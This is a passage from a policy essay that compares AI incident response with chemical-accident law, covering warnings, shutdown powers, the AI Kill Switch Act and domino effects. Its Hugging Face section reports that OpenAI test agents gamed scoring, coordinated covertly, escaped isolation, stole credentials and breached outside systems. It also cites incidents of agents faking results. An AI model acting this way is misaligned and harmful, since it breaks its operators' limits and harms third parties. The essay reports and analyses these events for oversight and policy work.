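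Most of these objections apply much less to a telephone call than to a full written account. A developer could have an hour after discovery to tell a duty officer that one of its agents is active on outside systems, which systems they are and whether it can stop the agent. A written report could follow within 72 hours, and a root-cause analysis some weeks later. The developer could skip the call if the incident was already over and had done no serious harm.

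The authority that receives a report also has to act on it promptly. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. The agency took another five days to tell the national cyber security centre, and officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing a week later. If the agent had still been active, an earlier email to the same address might have made little difference.

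## Containing an AI incident and protecting the public

After a chemical accident, the operator tries to stop the release while the public authority warns people and tells them whether to stay indoors or leave. The two jobs depend on each other, because staying indoors protects people only for a limited time. If the concentration outside is steady, the concentration inside a closed house, as a share of the outdoor level, is roughly:

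Indoor share = 1 − e^(−n × t)

Here n is the number of times an hour that outside air replaces the air in the house, and t is the time in hours. In a house where n is 0.5, the indoor level reaches about 22 percent of the outdoor level after half an hour and 86 percent after four hours. Residents who shut their windows avoid most of the exposure if the operator stops the leak within twenty minutes. If the leak lasts all afternoon, they would have been safer leaving early by a road clear of the cloud. Once the cloud has gone, the air is worse indoors than outside, so officials have to send another message telling people to open their windows.

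Responding to an AI incident also requires someone to stop the cause and someone to protect the people it could affect. Published practices and proposals have so far dealt mostly with stopping the cause.

### Sirens, phone alerts and how people respond

A town beside a chemical plant has good reason to use both sirens and mobile phone alerts. A siren reaches people outdoors within seconds and does not depend on the telephone network. But residents have to know beforehand what it means, and someone asleep with the windows shut may not hear it. A phone alert can explain what has happened and what to do. Phone masts broadcast it to every compatible phone in range, including visitors' phones, so the authorities do not need anyone's number. The alert does not reach phones that are switched off, and it fails where the masts have lost power.

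Even when a warning is issued quickly, people may not act on it right away. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), reviewing decades of research in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, found that people usually seek confirmation first by ringing relatives, turning on the news or watching what the neighbours do. People respond better when a warning includes the danger, the place, what to do and by when, and comes from a source they trust.

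The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Mileti and Sorensen thought that false alarms do little damage if officials explain afterwards why they gave the warning. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas that had had more false alarms, which suggests that some residents had stopped responding. An authority also needs a quick way to withdraw a mistaken warning. Hawaii's emergency agency had no standard procedure for this when it wrongly warned the whole state of an incoming missile in January 2018, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

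Sometimes far more people evacuate than officials advise. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all. A survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that about 144,000 people had left. Extra traffic on that scale can block the roads for the people in most danger.

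None of this research dealt with AI. Many people who live where tornadoes are common know roughly what to do when they get a tornado warning, but hardly anyone would know what to do about an AI agent that its developer could not stop.

### Ways to stop an AI system

AI has several counterparts to closing a valve. Some are in the developer's hands and others belong to whoever runs the affected service.

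| Measure | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | The developer stops it from answering everyone, or only certain customers | Someone else holds a copy |
| Cut network access | The agent can no longer reach outside systems | It has already set something running elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials, such as passwords and digital keys | The agent can no longer log in to the accounts it was using | Nobody has a full list of those accounts |
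| Patch | The owner of a target repairs the weakness | The agent is already inside, or other owners have not installed the repair |
| Roll back | The developer or operator returns to an earlier version of a model or system | The earlier version has the same fault, or the backup is damaged |
| Run the service by hand | Staff keep the service going without AI | Too few staff know how to do the work |

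Suppose an AI agent that orders medicines for a hospital starts cancelling the orders. The hospital can revoke the agent's login within minutes, without waiting for the developer, while pharmacists place urgent orders by telephone. Revoking the login affects only that hospital. But if the agent is using another account that nobody knew about, the cancellations continue, and the developer may have to suspend the model. If the developer can't suspend it for one hospital alone, every other hospital that uses the model loses it too.

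In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. The department lifted the controls later that month. An emergency order could also cut off more people than it covers if a developer has not built finer controls beforehand.

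In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations that use AI to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking their live systems, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The SANS Institute, a security-training company, asks whether organisations could switch to computing capacity they control if their model provider refused service during an incident, and whether they have rehearsed for two serious incidents in the same week. These are sensible questions for a hospital, but it would also need to test a backup model, as it would a backup generator.

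Suspending a model works only while somebody responsible controls the computers it runs on, so it does nothing about stolen weights or downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Cloud companies may be able to find and stop copies on their own machines, but not on a private machine in another country. The remaining protection is mostly up to the potential targets. A water company, for example, can patch its systems, disconnect the most important ones from the internet and prepare to operate manually. Like telling residents to shut their windows during a chemical release, these measures can reduce the harm but do not stop its source.

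### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten key practices for AI incidents during training and evaluation. They are the closest thing the United States has to an official outline for a developer's playbook. A playbook is the written sequence of roles, triggers and steps for one kind of incident. The examples in the table draw on the agencies' text and on a summary in the National Law Review.

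| Stage | Key practice | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give agents only the access they need; build ways to stop them quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Define warning signs and severity scores; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, its software and its network traffic |
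| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Keep agents away from the monitoring systems and logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep logs that show what each agent did |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the affected agents automatically; pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
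| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties, then share further information voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish when and where the law requires |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Neither definition requires anyone to have been hurt, so they cover far more than most American reporting laws do. They also cover actions with effects outside computer systems. For example, an agent could cause a control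 incident by making unauthorised payments or moving machinery without permission.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal tricks an agent into shutting down a hospital's systems, the agencies would not treat this as a control incident. The distinction helps engineers find out what went wrong with the model, but it doesn't help anyone plan protective action, because the patients face the same danger either way.

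The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They may also apply to companies that use such agents, but the agencies did not write them for the hospitals or water companies affected by an incident. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal guidance. Even so, a law firm writing in the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. This is plausible, because a judge with no other official standard would probably consult this one.

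Preserving evidence could conflict with stopping the agent. Operators at a chemical plant would not leave a valve open to preserve the scene for investigators. The agencies' solution is continuous, tamper-resistant logging, so that the company can stop the agent at once and study the record later.

A larger weakness is that the trigger for a response is not standardised. The agencies ask companies to set their own severity scores and list a scoring system among the subjects for future work. Until there is a common scale, one developer could treat an agent's contact with an outside computer as an emergency while another opened a routine ticket. A developer can still write a usable playbook by tying the first steps to events that a monitor can detect. For example, if an agent contacted any computer outside its approved list, software could pause it without a manager's permission. An engineer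 on call would then revoke the agent's credentials and check similar agents, and the company would telephone the computer's owner. Someone who was not under pressure to finish the training run would decide whether to restart the agent.

The ten practices include warning affected organisations, but they include little that would help the general public. A company could follow all of them and still not know what to tell a patient whose hospital had lost its records.

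### When the developer cannot stop the system

The federal practices largely assume that the company can still shut its agents down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) covers catastrophic incidents in which it cannot. The paper separates cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it is only extremely costly. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and governments can only try to prevent the situation by making infrastructure harder to take over. If it is extremely costly, they need a plan to contain the system and then remove the threat.

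Containment in this sense means denying the system what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Gruetzemacher warns against lifting these measures too early, because a system that has only been contained may start again, for example from dormant copies it left on other devices. The seventh federal practice, that companies should verify containment before they resume, applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

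Gruetzemacher recommends different responses depending on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. If it is, officials should have increasingly severe measures ready, beginning with monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. The next level includes shutting down parts of the network and denying the system computing power. At the highest level, governments would shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

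Circuit breakers are needed when control is lost by accident, such as when many agents react to one another faster than people can follow. These automatic cut-offs are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Gruetzemacher argues that governments and companies could install them now with little political difficulty.

This is a useful distinction, but officials may not be able to make it in the first hour. An agent that keeps reconnecting could be resisting them or could be caught in a faulty loop. The paper doesn't cover detection and verification, although it says the response should work even when they work badly. A circuit breaker seems the better first step when the cause is unclear, because a mistake is easy to reverse. It may be hard to build outside a single company, though. A stock exchange controls its own trading system, but nobody controls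 all the computers that run AI agents. A circuit breaker would also do little about another case the paper calls accidental, in which a society slowly becomes too dependent on AI to switch it off.

The paper is a conceptual framework, and nobody has tested its most severe measures. Its advice on resilience is easier to accept, because officials will be more willing to cut a network if they know hospitals can work without it.

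### The AI Kill Switch Act

American officials do not yet have a dedicated legal power to order an AI company to shut down a model in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create one at the federal level. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself.

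The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to stop an AI model from running, cut off all or some of its users, and shut it down. These duties would apply if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million, and the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days, and would have to consider milder measures such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

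The bill lists four kinds of incident that allow the secretary of homeland security to issue an order:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

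The last of these is very broad. A customer-service agent that gave refunds against company policy might meet it. The main protection against misuse is the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident. The trigger is narrow in another respect, because the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Strong evidence that a model was about to kill people would not be enough unless the model had already done something else on the list.

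The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether it would still cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Officials could argue that a test ends once the agents leave the controlled environment. But the bill applies to systems that a company makes available to others, so it may not cover an unreleased model even outside that environment. Congress could fix both problems with a few words, and should, because several of the best-known incidents of 2026 began in testing.

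A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no date or condition for ending an order, so a company whose model was safe again would have to persuade the secretary or the court to lift it. Congress would receive a report on each order but would not have to approve it.

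A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the system for a company that only just met the revenue test. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. In that case the more serious threat would be a lawsuit by the attorney general, which the bill also allows.

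Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That seems unfair, since the draft is dated 13 July, before the Hugging Face attack became public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises better objections in the same article. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and he fears that companies would only meet the official standard instead of competing on safety.

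Thierer may well be right about speed, because an order requires an official finding and consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, which could easily take longer than the attack. But the bill would also make companies build and maintain the means of stopping their models, which they could use without waiting for an order. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI as saying that no law now guarantees that companies can stop their models. The duty to be able to shut down a model therefore looks more valuable than the government's power to order a shutdown.

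As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ended on 3 January. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, which should help him reintroduce the bill if it fails.

### California's proposal

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required a kill switch. In September 2026 he asked state agencies for recommendations on one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, as well as agents that defeated their developers' security. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November.

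A California proposal would give the developer the first responsibility for containing a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could issue an immediate order if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

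Companies would also have to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers. Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *California Moves to Wrest the AI Off Switch from Companies* says that independent bodies would regularly test these procedures and check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the report. Involving cloud providers improves on the federal bill, which places its duties on the AI company, because a cloud provider may be able to turn off a machine when the developer's controls have failed.

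| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four listed kinds of incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control, when the company cannot or will not act |
| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA | State officials; the governor's announcement does not name an office |
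| Limit on the order | Proportionate to the incident | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Review | Request to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Court review, with the order in force unless a court suspends it |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | None given in the governor's announcement |
| End of the order | No date or condition | Officials withdraw it once the imminent danger has passed |
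| Status in late November 2026 | In a House committee | A recommendation that needs legislation |

California's trigger is better suited to an emergency because officials could act before harm occurs. Its rule for ending an order is also better, although the officials who issued the order would apparently decide when the danger had passed. The missing details matter, particularly the name of the office. The Governor of California describes the power as belonging to "the state", so a developer would not know which office to list as an emergency contact.

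California's proposal has a fair chance of becoming law in some form. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

### How much evidence an order should need

The Cato Institute wants strict limits on any emergency power over AI. Besides requiring objective findings by people independent of the company, it proposes that a governor's emergency declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. Legislatures would also list the powers that apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over private property. Cato is writing mainly about governors' general powers, but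 its argument applies equally to a shutdown order with no end date. Emergency powers have outlasted emergencies before. In Michigan, a 1945 law let governors extend their declarations indefinitely until the state's supreme court struck down the law during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The usual reply is that a government that waits for certainty will act too late. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), in its analysis of SB 53, quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk. That passage was about whether to legislate, but the argument is stronger in an emergency, when there is less time to decide whether to stop a model. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Chemical emergency plans can also take effect before the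 harm is certain.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far both sides can be right. Stopping a model is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of stopping it, which means that:

p > C / (e × L)

Here p is the probability that the model will cause the harm if nobody stops it, L is the size of that harm, C is the cost of the shutdown, and e is the share of the harm that the shutdown would prevent. Suppose the possible harm is $1 billion, the shutdown would prevent all of it, and each day without the model costs its users $10 million. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if p is above 1 percent. A thirty-day shutdown costs $300 million, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 30 percent.

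Now suppose that copies of the model are already running elsewhere, so a shutdown would prevent only a fifth of the harm. The one-day suspension then needs a probability above 5 percent. The thirty-day suspension would need one above 150 percent, so on these figures no evidence could justify it. Officials should therefore consider both how dangerous the model is and how much harm a shutdown would still prevent.

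Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and if millions of people could die, the formula justifies almost any order even when the probability is tiny. This is another form of Cato's concern, because an official can justify anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The practical answer is to let weak evidence support a short order and require much stronger evidence to extend it. Cato says its reforms would not prevent a governor from acting in the first hours of a crisis. A first order might last three days, after which an independent technical body would have to confirm the danger, because fourteen days would be a long wait for a hospital that had lost an important system over a false report.

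### What an AI warning could tell people to do

A shutdown order protects the public only indirectly, and it can itself create a need for warnings. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to tell its users, as far as practicable, about an order and how it might affect them. A clinic that learns an hour ahead that its AI system will stop can print the day's appointments while it still has access to them.

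A public warning is useful if people can do something specific in response. Suppose an AI assistant with access to customers' email and bank accounts begins making payments nobody asked for. The developer has suspended the assistant, but some payments are still going through. The developer could tell customers to disconnect the assistant from their bank, check every payment since Tuesday and ring the bank on the number printed on their card. Each step reduces the harm, and customers can take them in a few minutes. The developer knows who its customers are, so it doesn't need to alarm anyone else.

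The message should not contain a link, because criminals would copy the message within hours, and customers used to following links in such warnings would be easy to rob. The company should send the warning by more than one route, since a notice inside the assistant won't reach people who can no longer open it. The company should also send the bank the same warning before it warns customers, or the bank's telephone staff will tell callers that nothing is wrong.

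Suppose a developer has lost control of a frontier model and believes that copies are running on computers it cannot identify. Nobody knows what the copies will do. A phone alert to the whole country could say what had happened, but it could not tell a household how to be safer. Telling people to unplug their computers would probably make matters worse, because the copies would mostly be running elsewhere and families would lose their means of getting further instructions. Many people would do something anyway, such as withdrawing cash or buying fuel. At Three Mile Island, far more people left than the governor had advised to leave. If nothing happened after the alert, people might take the next one less seriously.

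Officials could still tell the public through an ordinary announcement, and people may reasonably think they have a right to know. Urgent warnings should go to organisations that can act on them, such as cloud companies that can search for copies of the AI and hospitals that can prepare to work by hand. A phone alert would become useful if the copies began to disrupt a particular service. If they interfered with a water treatment works, for example, the alert could tell the people it supplies not to drink the tap water and where to collect bottled water. Officials can write and test those instructions now.

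## Accidents that spread from one site to another

When something goes wrong at a chemical plant, nearby households and the fuel depot next door both need a warning, but the depot could also catch fire and make the accident worse. Seveso III uses the term "domino effect" for an accident at one installation that causes or worsens an accident at another, and it gives authorities and neighbouring operators a separate duty to prepare for it.

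### The duty on neighbouring sites

*Article 9 Domino effects* requires the competent authority to identify establishments, or groups of them, where a major accident could be more likely or more harmful because of their location, proximity to one another and stocks of dangerous substances. The authority uses the operators' notifications and safety reports, and it can ask for more information or inspect the sites. The article covers both tiers of establishment, so a small depot can belong to a group because it is next to a refinery.

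The authority has this job because each operator knows its own tanks but may not know what the company across the road stores. If the authority has information about a site's surroundings that the operator left out, the authority must pass on whatever the operator needs.

The operators in a group must then exchange "suitable information" so that each can account for the overall hazard in its safety report and internal emergency plan. They must also cooperate to inform the public and nearby businesses that the directive does not cover, and to supply information for the external emergency plan. Article 9 does not define "suitable information", so two competitors could arguably comply by exchanging summaries once a year, although a direct line between their control rooms would be far more useful in the first ten minutes of a fire.

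### Calculating whether the next tank will fail

Engineers begin a domino assessment with a primary event, such as an explosion at one site, and calculate the heat, blast or flying fragments that would reach the next vessel. They compare the result with an escalation threshold. *Threshold-Based Approach* (Cozzani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a conservative value below which a second accident is not considered credible.

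The blast threshold depends on the vessel. *Domino Effect Analysis in Industrial Sites* (Sandoval, Vallée and colleagues, 2019) reproduces thresholds by Cozzani and Salzano, in millibars (mbar) above normal air pressure. An atmospheric tank stores liquid at roughly normal pressure.

| Damage | Atmospheric tank | Horizontal vessel | Small vessel | Pressurised vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 70 | 140 | 120 | 300 |
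| Medium leak | 160 | 370 | 370 | 380 |
| Collapse | 200 | 450 | 590 | 610 |

The lowest figure is almost the same as the 1 psi (69 mbar) that marks the edge of an American worst-case explosion zone. By that measure, an atmospheric tank about 365 metres from the ten-tonne propane explosion calculated earlier could start leaking.

Suppose an explosion at a gas depot produces a blast pressure of 180 mbar at a petrol tank owned by the company next door. That is above the tank's threshold for a medium leak, which could feed a fire or a second explosion. A pressurised vessel in the same place should survive, because 180 mbar is well below its lowest threshold.

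The next step is to estimate how likely the tank is to fail. Cozzani and Salzano also published a formula for atmospheric tanks:

Y = −18.96 + 2.44 × ln(P)

P is the blast pressure in pascals, and Y is a score that statistical tables convert into a probability, with 5 meaning 50 percent. For 180 mbar, or 18,000 pascals, Y is about 4.95, which gives a 48 percent chance of damage. The last step is a multiplication:

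Domino frequency = primary frequency × probability of escalation

If the gas depot has such an explosion once in 10,000 years on average, the petrol tank will suffer a domino accident about 4.8 times in 100,000 years. This assumes that any damage leads to a second accident, which is pessimistic because leaking petrol still has to ignite.

Suppose the tank would fail by itself only once in 100,000 years. Accidents spreading from the neighbour's site raise the total to 5.8 failures per 100,000 years, so an owner who looked only at its own equipment would miss more than four-fifths of the risk. This is the best argument for requiring the two companies to talk to each other.

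The result depends heavily on the threshold. French safety reports generally use a blast threshold of 200 mbar, so a planner following them would stop at the first comparison and record no domino effect, even though the formula gives almost an even chance of damage. Sandoval and colleagues warn that relying on thresholds alone can give either overcautious or dangerous results. They suggest starting with thresholds and using more detailed models where the answer matters.

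Fire is slower than blast, which gives emergency crews some time. In figures that Sandoval and colleagues cite, a half-full 15-cubic-metre vessel of liquefied gas bursts after about six minutes in a fire if it has no pressure-relief valve. With a valve, it does not burst, but a 60-cubic-metre vessel bursts after about eight minutes even with one. A fire crew that knows which vessel is next door can decide whether to cool it or move everyone back.

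Most chains of accidents are short. According to Sandoval and colleagues, 62 percent of the domino accidents in a French database had one further step and 34 percent had two.

### The Buncefield fire

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. The vapour formed a large cloud and exploded at about six in the morning. Fire spread to more than 20 large tanks, including some on a neighbouring operator's site, and burned for days. The accident injured 43 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday, when the surrounding business park was nearly empty.

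Three companies ran sites at the depot, and Britain already had a version of the domino duty under Seveso II. That duty would not have been enough, because operators can share information only about accidents they have thought of, and planners had treated a large fire in one place as the worst case. The official inquiry, the Major Incident Investigation Board, found that the emergency plans did not cover an explosion followed by fires in many tanks. The Board put the blast pressure in nearby car parks at 700 to 1,000 mbar, enough to collapse every kind of vessel in the table above.

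Information about everyday operations mattered too. Another company controlled two of the three pipelines that supplied the depot. According to the regulators' later account, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the staff watching the tank had little control over them and did not know that the flow into the tank rose shortly before the explosion. Equipment and maintenance were mainly at fault, since the tank's gauge had stuck and its separate overflow switch did not work. But a telephone call about the flow would have given the staff a chance to notice the failure.

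The blast also affected people far outside any planning zone. It wrecked the offices of Northgate, a computer services company in the business park that ran systems for customers around the country. Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, about 60 kilometres away, lost the system it used to admit and discharge patients, and staff had to work by hand. The authorities would have needed Northgate's customer list to identify the hospital as at risk, because a map would have shown only the depot's neighbours.

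### How well authorities have carried out the duty

Nobody outside the national authorities can easily tell how many domino groups those authorities have identified. A Commission report on Seveso II, published by EU Monitor, lists identifying these groups among the authorities' most important duties. The European Commission's review of 2019 to 2022 gives figures for external plans, public information and inspections but none for domino groups, although governments were asked for the number of groups on the reporting form for those years. The European Union had 11,059 Seveso establishments in 2022, and the review does not include the number that belonged to a domino group.

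Even a published count would be little evidence of whether neighbours shared anything useful. Inspectors have found this hard to check. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, inspectors struggle to establish that each company has taken all the necessary measures where many sites adjoin, and some of the neighbours are not covered by the Seveso rules. The problem was common enough that inspectors from across the EU produced guidance on it, the Joint Research Centre's *Chemical Hazards Risk Management in Industrial Parks and Domino Effect Establishments* (2012).

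A better measure would be the share of groups that have rehearsed a warning between their control rooms in the past three years. Governments could collect it alongside their figures on tested emergency plans.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest AI counterpart to a domino accident so far began inside OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, but its public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards.

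The agents found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them all with software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and came to believe that Hugging Face held clues to how the scoring worked.

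Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. They obtained passwords and keys for its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging platform, and downloaded four private collections of its source code. They also reached users' private data and copied some of it to public pages. It took them under 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

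The agents took over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it to reach Hugging Face. Modal said the attack did not compromise its platform. The agents also stored stolen material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
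| 27 June | A security alert leads to the cybersecurity test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared service, and rebuilds it | OpenAI, and JFrog, the service's developer |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder but cannot identify it |
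| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected | Neither company knows the cause |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were responsible | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

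Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an AI agent was behind the attack, but not whose. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

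Accounts of the discovery differ slightly. In its lawsuit, California says OpenAI reported learning of its agents' actions only from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that it first found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, then contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and that an OpenAI address had appeared in its records. This exchange took place a week after the attack had ended, when each company knew only part of what had happened.

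The first failure to share information happened within OpenAI. One team saw unauthorised internet access in May, and on-call staff traced an alert to the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response were not aware of the board or its significance in early July. It concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

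On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model came across keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the shared service. This is like a second fire at a chemical plant starting from embers that nobody had put out.

The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues was limited to six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, and did not examine the company's response or remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The number of agents involved is therefore better established than OpenAI's account of who knew what.

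Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest case dated from April. Software that one of the models had released also ran on 15 systems.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Many of these were probably less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI agents break into other companies.

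### What a neighbours' duty could have changed

An authority applying Article 9 to OpenAI before July could have looked for its connections to other companies, since distance would not have helped. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and kept test material there, and its agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. Those connections would have been ample reason to put the two companies in one group.

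They could then have exchanged the names of people to call at any hour, the internet addresses the test systems used, and the dates of risky tests. An engineer at Hugging Face who saw one of those addresses during the attack could have called OpenAI and asked it to stop the test. Nobody has published the date Hugging Face first noticed the address, so we cannot say how many hours this would have saved, but both companies would have known whom to contact well before 20 July.

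An authority would have had much less chance of predicting the customer's application at Modal or the account at the unnamed company because agents, unlike a petrol fire, can choose any reachable system that serves their purpose. A complete list of OpenAI's possible neighbours would include much of the internet, too many companies to share sensitive test dates with. A short list is still worthwhile, provided it starts with the services that a test refers to, those whose credentials the agents might find, and the suppliers that these services have in common. For everyone else, a developer could publish one emergency number and answer it day and night.

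The chemical calculation is harder to copy. An engineer can estimate the blast pressure at a tank, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much agent activity it takes to breach a company. Multiplying a primary frequency by an escalation probability without data for either would give a result that looks more precise than it is. Developers could begin by recording how many escapes from tests reached an outside system, and how many of those then reached a second one.

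### When many services fail at once

Article 9 is designed for an accident that spreads from one site to another. This takes time, even if only a few minutes, and someone can use that time to stop the spread by cooling a tank, or by closing an account the agents are using.

If twenty hospitals use the same AI model and it stops working, they all lose it at once. No hospital has endangered another, and a warning from one would reach the others after their own systems had failed. The July 2024 IT outage was similar. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, without spreading from one computer to another.

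Suppose each of the twenty hospitals has a 1 percent chance of losing its AI system on a given day, so that the group averages one failure every five days. If the hospitals use unrelated systems, the chance that five or more fail on the same day is about one in 700,000. If they all use one model, and only the model can fail, the average stays the same but the chance that all twenty fail together is one in 100.

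Each hospital's own risk assessment would look the same in both cases. Meetings between neighbours would not reliably reveal the shared model, because the hospitals could be in different countries. The remedy also differs, because the hospitals need a backup more than a warning.

The two kinds of accident can also combine. Agents that broke into a developer's systems could damage a model that thousands of services relied on. Article 9 would be relevant to the break-in, but the authorities would need a map of which services depend on which models to deal with the effects.

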